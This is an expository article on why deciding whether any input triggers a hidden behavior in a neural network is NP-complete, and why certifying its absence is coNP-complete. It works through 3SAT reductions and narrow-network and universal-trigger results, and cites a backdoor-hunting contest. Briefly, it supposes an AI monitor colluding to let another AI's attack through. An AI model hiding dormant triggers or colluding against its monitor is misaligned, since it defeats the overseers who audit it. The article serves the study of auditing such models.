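# The Computational Hardness of Deciding Whether Any Input Triggers a Behavior in a Neural Network

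## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large collection of stored numbers called weights. The question is whether, given those weights and a description of a bad output, any input produces that output. Computer scientists have proved that this question is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that answers it quickly for every network, and most experts doubt one exists. Some writers on AI safety conclude from this that no inspection of a model's weights can rule out a dormant behavior, which is one that stays hidden until the right input triggers it.

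Suppose an auditor has the full weights of a language model that behaved well on every prompt she tried, and she wants to know whether any other prompt would make it misbehave. The trading firm Jane Street turned this situation into a public contest in February 2026. Its staff trained hidden behaviors into three language models that otherwise "behave like ordinary conversational models", according to the announcement reproduced in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights, 671 billion numbers per model, and a much smaller model to warm up on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, citing an update from the firm, reports that three people found the full trigger for one of the large models and nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two.

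A *triggering input* is any input on which the network produces the specified behavior, whether or not anyone intended it to. The warmup model's makers meant it to respond oddly to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when a prompt merely mentioned pi. A definition that counted only the planted string would have missed those prompts.

### The question in symbols

Let N be a network that outputs a single number N(x), a score for how strongly its response to the input x shows the bad behavior. Let X be the set of allowed inputs and t a threshold. The *trigger question* is then:

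Is there an x in X with N(x) ≥ t?

*Ruling out* triggering inputs means showing that N(x) < t for every x in X. The question depends on the set X as well as the network. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and for a language model it might contain every prompt up to some length.

Formal verification, the field that tries to prove that systems meet their specifications, uses a slightly more general form of the question. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) ask whether some input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another. The condition N(x) ≥ t is an output list with one inequality.

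A language model outputs text rather than a score. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) therefore adds a judge, a fast program that returns 1 if the model's output leaks protected content and 0 otherwise. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the model and judge together act as N, and t is 1. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> prompts of four tokens.

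Most of the theorems concern *ReLU networks*. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). A network with a single unit is enough to show the idea:

N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

When t = 1, the only triggering input is (1, 1), but when t = 0.5 there are infinitely many, including (0.8, 0.7). The unit is on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and off otherwise. In a larger network, the *activation pattern* for a given input is the record of which units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every unit either passes z unchanged or contributes zero, so the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyze, but m units allow up to 2<sup>m</sup> patterns.

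### Finding one and showing there is none

Complexity theorists count a method as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. Running a network once is efficient in this sense because it takes about one multiplication per weight, but trying all 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits is not. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method answers correctly in every case.

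*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true under some assignment of values. An assignment that makes the formula true is a proof of "yes", and it can be checked by substituting the values. *coNP* is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. An example is whether a formula is true under *every* assignment, since a single assignment that makes it false proves the answer is "no".

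A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list can also find the smallest if we flip the sign of every number first and flip the sign of the result. If problem A reduces to problem B, then B is at least as hard as A, ignoring the time the translation takes. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

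The trigger question belongs to NP because an auditor can check a proposed triggering input quickly by running the model on it. If inputs can be arbitrary real numbers, a triggering input could have too many digits to write down, so Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the short proof instead. Given the pattern, finding an input that fits it is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The question is also NP-hard, by a reduction that turns each formula into a network that reaches its threshold exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

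An auditor who suspects that the answer is "no" has no comparable help, because "no" is a claim about every input in X. For language models with a judge and a fixed output for each prompt, Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete and that deciding whether the model is free of leaks is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists also doubt, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs covers every leak-free model. For some leak-free models, then, even a colleague with unlimited computing time might be unable to give the auditor a short proof.

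### Queries and weights

An auditor with *black-box* access can run the model on inputs of her choice and see the outputs. With *white-box* access, she can also see the weights and every intermediate value the network computes.

Queries alone are an inefficient way to find a well-hidden trigger. If exactly one string of n bits is a triggering input, and the output on every other string gives no hint of where it is, the order in which the auditor tries strings doesn't matter. She needs about 2<sup>n−1</sup> attempts on average if each string is equally likely to be the trigger. For n = 60, at a million attempts per second, that takes about 18,000 years. To confirm by queries alone that no trigger exists, she has to try all 2<sup>n</sup> strings.

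Feng and Stiller measured a small version of the same problem. They fine-tuned language models on planted secrets and recorded the response to every prompt in sets of 4,096, so they knew exactly which prompts leaked the secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt leaked it. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41 percent of these combinations. Most of the combinations must have had several leaking prompts, since a sample of that size would miss a single leaking prompt about 94 percent of the time.

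Two impossibility theorems extend the point to any finite set of tests. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for every finite test suite, some policy (a rule that maps inputs to actions) passes all the tests but is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates a similar theorem with a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a parameter θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so an auditor who tests only other inputs cannot tell them apart. An auditor who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Both theorems are about testing, so they don't limit what an auditor could deduce from a network's weights.

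How much the weights can help is clearest in an artificial case. Take a network with four binary inputs and one unit:

N(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2).

The network outputs 1 on the string 1011 and 0 on the other fifteen. Finding that string with black-box access takes about eight tries on average. Someone who has the weights can read it directly from their signs, because a positive weight means 1 and a negative weight means 0. The same construction works for 60 bits, where querying would take millennia and reading the signs would take a minute. Triggers in real models are not this easy to read, but any method that beats exhaustive search on a well-hidden trigger has to use the weights.

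### How the question reached AI safety

Verification researchers first asked the question about classifiers in safety-critical settings such as autonomous driving, where a proof that no permitted input leads to a dangerous output would be valuable. AI safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well now but would behave badly in some other situation. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe a language-model agent that acts innocuously in one context and in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would insert a backdoor into code or lie. They want a method that produces the second context from the first. They find the task frustratingly concrete: "find a string that when run through the same model produces a bad result".

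They expect the search to need white-box methods, though a success is easy to confirm from outputs alone. Problems in NP similarly have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. One use they have in mind is testing an AI monitor that might be colluding with the AI it watches. The method could find an input on which the monitor deliberately lets an attack through. When they wrote, none of the approaches they had considered worked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body behind this work, has since put the problem to outside researchers as a question in complexity theory. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda, UK AISI asks whether eliciting bad contexts is provably possible in any nontrivial setting.

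In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave to a UK AISI meeting in October 2025, Aaronson asks what one can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time beyond what black-box access reveals. He says that deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is "just provably NP-hard". The NP-hardness is proven, but it rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP are different. Finding backdoors that an attacker has hidden with cryptography is a separate problem, whose difficulty rests on the assumed strength of the cryptography and not on NP-completeness.

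Irving, Bloom and Korbak add a caveat about what the question should be. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get a model to produce what its training discourages, and it counts as a triggering input under the formal definition. As long as models remain open to jailbreaks, the answer to the trigger question over all possible prompts is yes, which is easy to establish but not useful. A commenter on the post made a stronger version of this point, citing evidence that controlling the numbers that represent a single input token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time.

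In the discussion that followed, one proposal was to narrow the question to plausible prompts, as measured by the probability a language model assigns to the text. Another was to look for scenarios that are believable to the model and in which it reasons coherently toward the bad act. Both would shrink the set of inputs that count, but the formal question stays the same if a fast program can test whether a prompt qualifies. Feng and Stiller show this by wrapping the model in a program that returns a harmless reply to every prompt outside the chosen set. Ruling out leaks for the wrapped model over all prompts is then the same as ruling them out for the original model over the smaller set. A third proposal was to ask whether the model is *unlikely* to behave badly on inputs that no adversary has chosen. This does change the question, because it concerns a probability rather than the existence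 of a triggering input.

### The skeptical argument

The argument from hardness to pessimism about inspecting weights has four steps:

1. Safety requires ruling out triggering inputs.
2. Ruling them out, for an arbitrary network, is as hard as an NP-complete problem.
3. So no efficient method works in general, unless P equals NP.
4. So inspecting a trained model's weights cannot give the assurance that safety requires.

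Yao assumes the first step almost word for word, counting an agent as safe only if it is "proven to not cause catastrophic harm for *any* possible input". The second step has to connect two questions, since ruling out a trigger is a coNP question and asking whether one exists is an NP question. The two always have opposite answers, so a fast method that always decides one also decides the other.

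Agarwal states the third step most systematically. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three. For networks that can simulate any computer program, Agarwal also claims undecidability, meaning that no procedure, however slow, always gives the right verdict. Agarwal grants that this stronger claim does not cover deployed language models, because their input length and numerical precision are limited, and that NP-hardness is the result that applies to them.

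Yao also takes the fourth step, telling lay readers that for powerful AI the time to run such a check "could exceed the age of the universe". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Yao and Agarwal but states the inference more cautiously. He describes their theorems as worst-case results that count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use but do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

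## Why finding a triggering input is NP-complete

The skeptical argument depends on its second step, the claim that ruling out triggering inputs is as hard as an NP-complete problem. The proof first shows that the trigger question is NP-hard, by reducing the 3SAT problem to it, and then shows that it belongs to NP.

### 3SAT

3SAT is satisfiability for formulas of one particular shape. A *literal* is a true-or-false variable or its negation. A *clause* joins three literals, on three different variables, with "or", and a 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Take this formula:

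(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

The first clause is false only when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true. The second is false only when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. The other six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

The fixed shape doesn't make the problem easier. One can split a longer clause such as (a or b or c or d) into (a or b or y) and (not y or c or d), where y is a new variable. Some value of y makes both new clauses true exactly when at least one of the four original literals is true. 3SAT is therefore still NP-complete, and it is a common starting point for hardness proofs about networks. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give a textbook version of such a proof.

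### Turning a formula into a network

The construction below comes from *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an informal web page, and is easier to check by hand than the published versions. The network has one input per variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Its output is a weighted sum of those units.

The difficulty is that the inputs are real numbers, so x₁ might be 0.3, which stands for neither true nor false. Linear inequalities on the inputs can't exclude such values, because any list of them that allows both −1 and +1 also allows everything in between. The network itself therefore has to give a lower score to inputs other than −1 and +1. A group of four units per variable does this:

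g(x) = −2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

The two middle terms add up to |x|. While x lies between −1 and 1, the outer two units are off, so g(x) = |x|, which rises from 0 in the middle to 1 at either end. Above 1, the unit ReLU(x − 1) turns on and

g(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x,

which falls as x grows. The same happens in mirror image below −1. The graph looks like a letter M with both peaks at height 1. So g(x) is at most 1 for every real x, and it equals 1 only at x = 1 and x = −1.

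Each clause gets one further unit. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for the values of its three literals, where the literal "xᵢ" has the value xᵢ and the literal "not xᵢ" has the value −xᵢ. The clause term is

−ReLU(−ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ − 2).

Suppose every input is +1 or −1. If all three literals are false, each ℓ is −1, so the unit receives 3 − 2 = 1 and the term subtracts 1 from the output. If at least one literal is true, the unit receives at most 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays off and the term subtracts nothing.

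For a formula with n variables, the output N(x) is the sum of the n unit groups and all the clause terms, and the threshold t is n. The claim is that some x has N(x) ≥ n exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

One direction of the proof is immediate. Given a satisfying assignment, we set each input to +1 or −1 to match it. Every unit group then contributes 1 and every clause term contributes 0, so the output is n.

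For the other direction, suppose that N(x) ≥ n for some real input x. Clause terms are never positive, so the unit groups must add up to at least n. There are n groups and none exceeds 1, so each must equal 1, and every coordinate of x is therefore +1 or −1. Since the groups total n, every clause term must be 0. If we read +1 as true and −1 as false, this means every clause has a true literal, so x gives a satisfying assignment.

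The translation is also fast, as a reduction must be. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 4n + m hidden units, so 100 variables and 400 clauses give 800 units. A program can write the weights in one pass through the formula. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, the trigger question is NP-hard.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove the same result with a slightly different network. They represent false and true by 0 and 1, allow only inputs between those two values, and ask whether the output equals n/2, the most it can be. Limiting the input range lets them use two units per variable instead of four. If the inputs are already discrete, as the tokens of a prompt are, the clause terms are enough without the unit groups.

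### A worked example

The formula above has three variables and two clauses, so its network has 14 hidden units and a threshold of 3:

N(x) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2)

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Unit groups | First clause term | Second clause term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
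| (1, 1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| (0.5, −1, 1) | 0.5 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (2, −1, 1) | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first input satisfies both clauses and reaches the threshold. The next two each make one clause false, which lowers the output by 1. In the last two rows, only x₁ changes, and the output falls by 0.5 when x₁ goes from 1 to 0.5 and by 1 when it goes from 1 to 2.

A formula that contains all eight possible clauses on three variables produces a network with no triggering input. Each clause excludes one of the eight assignments, so no assignment satisfies the formula. The network has 20 hidden units and never outputs more than 2. An auditor who knows the construction can confirm that the output never reaches 3 by testing the eight inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. With 100 variables, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> such inputs.

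### Why a "yes" has a short proof

For real-valued inputs, Sälzer and Lange show that the trigger question is in NP by using the activation pattern as the short proof. A program checks the proof by replacing each ReLU unit with linear conditions. If the pattern lists a unit with weighted sum z as on, the checker requires z ≥ 0 and sets the unit's output to z. If the pattern lists it as off, the checker requires z ≤ 0 and sets the output to 0. The checker then adds the conditions that x lies in X and that N(x) ≥ t. If linear inequalities describe X, as they do for a box of allowed inputs, all the conditions are linear, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether they have a solution.

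In the worked example, the pattern for the input (1, −1, 1) has three units on, namely ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) and ReLU(x₃), and the other eleven off. The conditions on the unit groups reduce to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1,

and the output becomes the linear expression x₁ − x₂ + x₃. Requiring it to be at least 3 leaves one solution, (1, −1, 1), and that solution also meets the two conditions that keep the clause units off.

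If the pattern instead has ReLU(−x₁) on and ReLU(x₁) off, the output becomes −x₁ − x₂ + x₃. But the first clause unit is still off, which requires −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2, so the output can't reach 3 and the linear program has no solution. A wrong pattern never produces a false "yes", because any solution to the linear program is a real triggering input. And if a triggering input exists, the pattern it produces gives a linear program with a solution.

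The 14 units allow 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 patterns. Many are impossible, such as any that requires x₁ to be both above 1 and below −1. Checking any one pattern is easy, so the hard part is knowing which to check. Sälzer and Lange extend the argument from ReLU to any unit whose function consists of finitely many straight pieces, by listing which piece each unit is on.

### The gap in the first proof

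In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program for verifying ReLU networks and argued in an appendix that the problem is NP-complete. Their argument for membership in NP looks simpler than the one above. They use the triggering input itself as the proof, and the checker runs the network on it and looks at the output.

Sälzer and Lange noticed that this argument leaves out a step. For a question to be in NP, every yes answer must have a short proof, one whose length stays below some fixed power of the size of the question. Running a network is fast relative to the number of digits in its input, but Katz and colleagues gave no limit on how many digits a triggering input might need. If some network's only triggering inputs had exponentially many digits, they would be too long to serve as proofs.

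Other kinds of equations do have this problem. The solutions of x² = 2 cannot be written exactly as fractions. Starting with 2 and squaring k times gives a number with about 2<sup>k</sup> binary digits, although the instructions take only k lines. A ReLU network multiplies its values by fixed weights and never by each other, so one would expect its triggering inputs to stay manageable in size, but this needs a proof.

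Sälzer and Lange obtain the proof from the linear programs. They assume that all the weights, and therefore all the numbers in the programs, are fractions. By a standard theorem, if such a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the program. One can look for this solution at a corner of the allowed region, where several of the inequalities hold with equality. Solving those equations gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants, which are sums of products of the program's coefficients, and the number of digits in a determinant grows only polynomially. Applying the theorem to the pattern of any triggering input shows that the network also has a triggering input of polynomial length, which can serve as a proof. The claim by Katz and colleagues was therefore correct, though their argument for it was incomplete. According to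 Sälzer and Lange, a later extended version of the Reluplex paper still lacked the missing bound.

The hardness half of the original proof also had a mistake. Katz and colleagues represented false and true by values near 0 and near 1. To keep each input x close to one of the two, they added units that compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small number ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 2ε, for example, the result is 0.

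This breaks the reduction. If every input is ½, each literal has the value ½, negated or not, so the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5. The clause units in the Reluplex construction treat any total of at least 1 as satisfied. The all-½ input would therefore be a triggering input for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones, so the existence of a triggering input would not show whether the formula is satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty units with ones that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the mistake slightly differently in their extended version. In the construction with inputs of +1 and −1, the group g serves the same purpose.

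### Why ruling out is coNP-complete

A network is *safe* if no allowed input triggers the behavior. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that a problem is coNP-complete exactly when the same problem with yes and no answers swapped is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete. The 3SAT construction shows this directly, since its network is safe exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

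This has a consequence for proofs of safety. A *proof system* for safety is a fast program that takes a network and a text offered as proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. It must never accept a proof for a network that has a triggering input. The proof can use any reasoning that the program can check quickly, such as a long case analysis, an algebraic bound on the output, or a formal account of what each part of the network computes.

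Unless NP equals coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without a short proof. Suppose some proof system had a short proof for every safe network. Then the question "Is this network safe?" would be in NP, because its "yes" answers would have short, quickly checkable proofs. Every question in coNP reduces to this one, so every question in coNP would also be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that every question in NP would then be in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

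This conclusion is stronger than saying that proofs of safety are slow to find, because for some safe networks no short proof exists in the chosen system. More computing time for the search therefore doesn't help. Any proof would be too long for a regulator to read, and for a large enough network it would be too long for the developer to write down. If short proofs existed and were only hard to find, a developer could use a year of computing time to find one and then publish it, and a regulator could check it in minutes.

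Concluding that some safe networks have no short proof of safety requires assuming that NP and coNP differ, which is a stronger assumption than P and NP differing. If P equaled NP, then NP would also equal coNP, because reversing the answers of a fast method for a problem gives a fast method for its complement. The converse might fail, since P and NP might differ even if NP equaled coNP. Every safe network would then have a short proof of safety, and the only difficulty would be finding it.

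The result also applies to the records that verification programs produce. A *complete verifier* is a program that always finds a triggering input or proves that there is none. Reluplex, for example, sometimes splits on a unit, which means it considers the cases where the unit is on and off separately. If every case ends in a contradiction, the tree of cases is a proof of safety. Katz and colleagues note that splitting in the simplest way produces 2<sup>n</sup> cases for n units in the worst case. Choosing well which unit to split next can shorten the tree a great deal. But unless NP equals coNP, even a verifier that always made the best choice would produce an impractically long tree for some safe networks.

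These results don't show that any particular network is impossible to certify. For any one safe network, a proof system could include the network's safety as an axiom, which would make the proof one line long. Many safe networks also have short proofs in ordinary systems. The network in the worked example has no triggering input if the threshold is 4, because the three unit groups contribute at most 1 each and the clause terms are never positive. The same argument shows that the network for any formula with n variables has no triggering input when the threshold is n + 1.

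### Which networks the proof covers

The networks in the proof have a single hidden ReLU layer, but *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* extends the result to all models that contain such a layer. Suppose an architecture includes a ReLU layer, and its other weights can be set to deliver the inputs to that layer and pass its result on unchanged. The architecture can then reproduce every network in the proof. A method that worked for all settings of the architecture's weights would also work for those networks, and so would decide 3SAT.

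Whether the other parts can be set this way depends on the architecture. Many deep networks have connections that carry values past a block of units, so setting the block's weights to zero removes it from the calculation. Components that rescale all their inputs need more care, as do units with a smooth curve in place of ReLU's sharp corner. For language models, Feng and Stiller reach the same conclusion without this step, in a separate proof that works with prompts and a judge.

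Restricting the allowed inputs to a smaller set need not make the problem easier either. The 3SAT network works only if each input can take the values −1 and +1, but Froese and colleagues prove that ruling out a triggering input is still coNP-hard when X is any set that contains a small ball, for any threshold. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. Deciding whether its points can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight is NP-complete. Their network has one input per point, and its output is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, where i and j are the edge's endpoints. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has such a division.

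Scaling all the inputs of this network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs arbitrarily close to zero. Froese and colleagues shift these inputs into a ball contained in X by changing the constants inside the units, and adjust the threshold by adding a constant to the output. They conclude that the hardness is "an intrinsic property of the ReLU layer itself".

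The claim that the trigger question is hard for an architecture covers all the weights the architecture could have, taken together. The 3SAT reduction sets every weight to match a formula, without any training. These weights don't have to be unusual numbers. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard, in deeper networks, when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. But a trained model that contains a ReLU layer has one particular set of weights, and the proof doesn't show that those weights encode any formula, let alone a hard one.

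The proof also relies on an exact threshold. If the formula is satisfiable, the network's highest output is n. If not, the output never exceeds n − 1, because every assignment makes some clause false, and moving the inputs away from ±1 to switch off that clause's unit lowers the output elsewhere by at least as much as it adds. With 1,000 variables, the highest outputs in the two cases can be as close as 1,000 and 999. An estimate that could be off by one percent would not reliably distinguish them, so this proof does not show whether such an estimate is also hard to compute.

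## How the difficulty changes with the network and with the question

The network built from a 3SAT formula has one input for every variable, so larger formulas need more inputs. A network with very few inputs, such as a controller that reads two sensors, is easier to audit if it also has only one hidden layer.

### Few inputs and one hidden layer

A ReLU unit with two inputs switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. Ten such units give ten lines, and the activation pattern stays the same throughout each region between them. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 conceivable patterns occur over a region.

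For n units and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For n = 10 and d = 2 this gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 again. If d is fixed, the sum grows like n<sup>d</sup>, so the auditor can list the regions and solve one linear program in each. A network with 1,000 units and two inputs has at most 500,501 regions, which is manageable. With 100 inputs, the maximum exceeds 10<sup>139</sup>.

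The running time is polynomial for each fixed d, but d is in the exponent. A better method might move d into a separate factor, with a running time such as 2<sup>d</sup> × n³. Complexity theorists call a problem with such a method *fixed-parameter tractable*. Froese and colleagues found such a method for a related question, whether a single ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)<sup>d</sup> times a polynomial. With five input variables and 1,000 units, that factor is 7,776, whereas n<sup>d</sup> is 10<sup>15</sup>.

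Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the trigger question probably has no method of this kind. They start with a graph in which every node has one of k colors, and ask whether one can pick a node of each color so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. No known algorithm for this problem confines k to a separate factor of its running time, and most theorists think none exists. The paper then turns the problem into a trigger question about a network with only k inputs, where the value of each input picks out a node of one color.

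To recognize edges, the reduction numbers the nodes so that each pair of nodes has a different sum. Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8. The possible red-blue sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the sum of the two inputs identifies the pair of nodes. The network's highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable choice of nodes exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

Froese and colleagues use the same reduction to show that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a widely used conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, that every method for 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it is true, listing all the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case. The problem is easy when the network has few inputs, but it quickly gets harder as inputs are added.

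### Deep and narrow networks

It also disappears as layers are added. Each region of the first hidden layer can split again at the second, and so on, so the count for L hidden layers of n units grows like n<sup>Ld</sup>. Even one input is enough for exponential growth. Take the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T twice gives two peaks, and applying it L times gives 2<sup>L</sup> straight pieces between 0 and 1. Thirty layers of two units produce about a billion pieces from 60 units.

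A question can be easy even when the function has many pieces. For example, it is easy to see that this zigzag never exceeds 1. To prove hardness, the network must be made to evaluate a formula on its pieces. Froese and colleagues do this for networks with one input and unlimited depth, and show that the trigger question is NP-hard for them. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also limits the width, and proves NP-completeness for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each hidden layer.

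Their network stores a whole assignment in one number. It uses base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so the assignment (true, false, true) becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Every valid number in the base-4 code lies either between ¼ and ½ or between ¾ and 1, so the network can change its output gradually in the gap between these intervals. Ordinary binary would not work, because reading the first digit would require the output to jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The network reads one digit, shifts the number along by one place, and updates a record of which clauses the assignment satisfies.

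But an auditor's question covers every x between 0 and 1, and almost none of these numbers encodes an assignment. The network can't round them to valid codes, because a continuous function that outputs only valid codes must be constant. Bournez and colleagues instead build a small subnetwork that outputs zero only near the 2<sup>n</sup> valid codes. Its graph repeats the same shape at smaller and smaller scales. Three units per layer are enough to read digits and evaluate clauses, and the fourth carries the subnetwork's error signal to the end, where it keeps invalid inputs from counting as triggers.

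The problem is easy for networks of width 1. The output of such a network can only rise or only fall, and each layer adds at most one bend, so a program can check every piece between bends. For inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, it is not known whether the problem is easy or hard at widths 2 and 3.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) use a different method to prove hardness at width 4, for networks with four inputs in a box. They simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and use one of the four values to flag any input that is not a valid encoding. They also prove hardness at width 6 for smooth units such as tanh and GELU, when the question allows a small tolerance in the output. They conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with a network's depth and not with its width. Large trained networks have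 many inputs and many layers, so none of the easy cases above covers them.

### One patch for every input

So far the auditor has looked for a single bad input. Someone attacking an image classifier may instead want a *universal trigger*, a patch such as a sticker that forces a chosen class whatever else is in the picture. The question is now whether there is a patch that makes the network output the chosen class for every setting of the remaining inputs.

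Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that detecting a universal trigger in a ReLU network is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete when the patch values come from a finite alphabet, such as black and white. Questions in NP have the form "is there a y that passes a quick check?" Questions in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> have the form "is there a y such that, for every z, the pair passes a quick check?" Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" gives another level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, in which NP is the first level and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> the second. Most theorists believe that all the levels are different.

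Unlike an ordinary triggering input, a universal trigger is therefore hard to confirm even after someone has found it. The auditor has to rule out every exception, which is a coNP-complete problem.

The question is in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> by a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 about statements involving addition and comparison of real numbers. Deciding such a statement belongs to the level of the polynomial hierarchy that matches its quantifier alternations, and a ReLU network with fixed weights can be translated into such a statement. A proof of hardness can start from a formula whose variables are split into two groups, one for the patch and one for the rest of the input. Deciding whether some setting of the patch variables makes the formula false for every setting of the others is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete.

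Wurm builds a network whose output, when every input is 0 or 1, is the number of clauses in a formula that those inputs satisfy. Rounding all the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers this output. Suppose the formula has m clauses and a classifier picks the target class whenever the output is below m − ½. A patch of zeros and ones then forces the target class exactly when no satisfying assignment agrees with it.

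A formula with two short clauses shows this. Let p be the patch, let q be the rest of the input, and take

(p or q) and (p or not q).

With p = 0, the formula requires q to be both true and false, so the count never exceeds 1 and the classifier always picks the target class. The patch p = 0 is a universal trigger. Now change the formula to

(p or q) and (not p or not q).

No black-or-white patch works here, because q = 1 satisfies both clauses when p = 0, and q = 0 satisfies both when p = 1.

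A gray patch does work on the second formula. At p = ½, Wurm's network gives both "p" and "not p" the value zero, so the count depends only on q. Since q can't make both "q" and "not q" true, the count is at most 1. Because a real-valued patch can succeed where every patch of zeros and ones fails, the reduction doesn't work for real-valued patches. The real-valued question is still in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, but it is not known whether it is also Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard.

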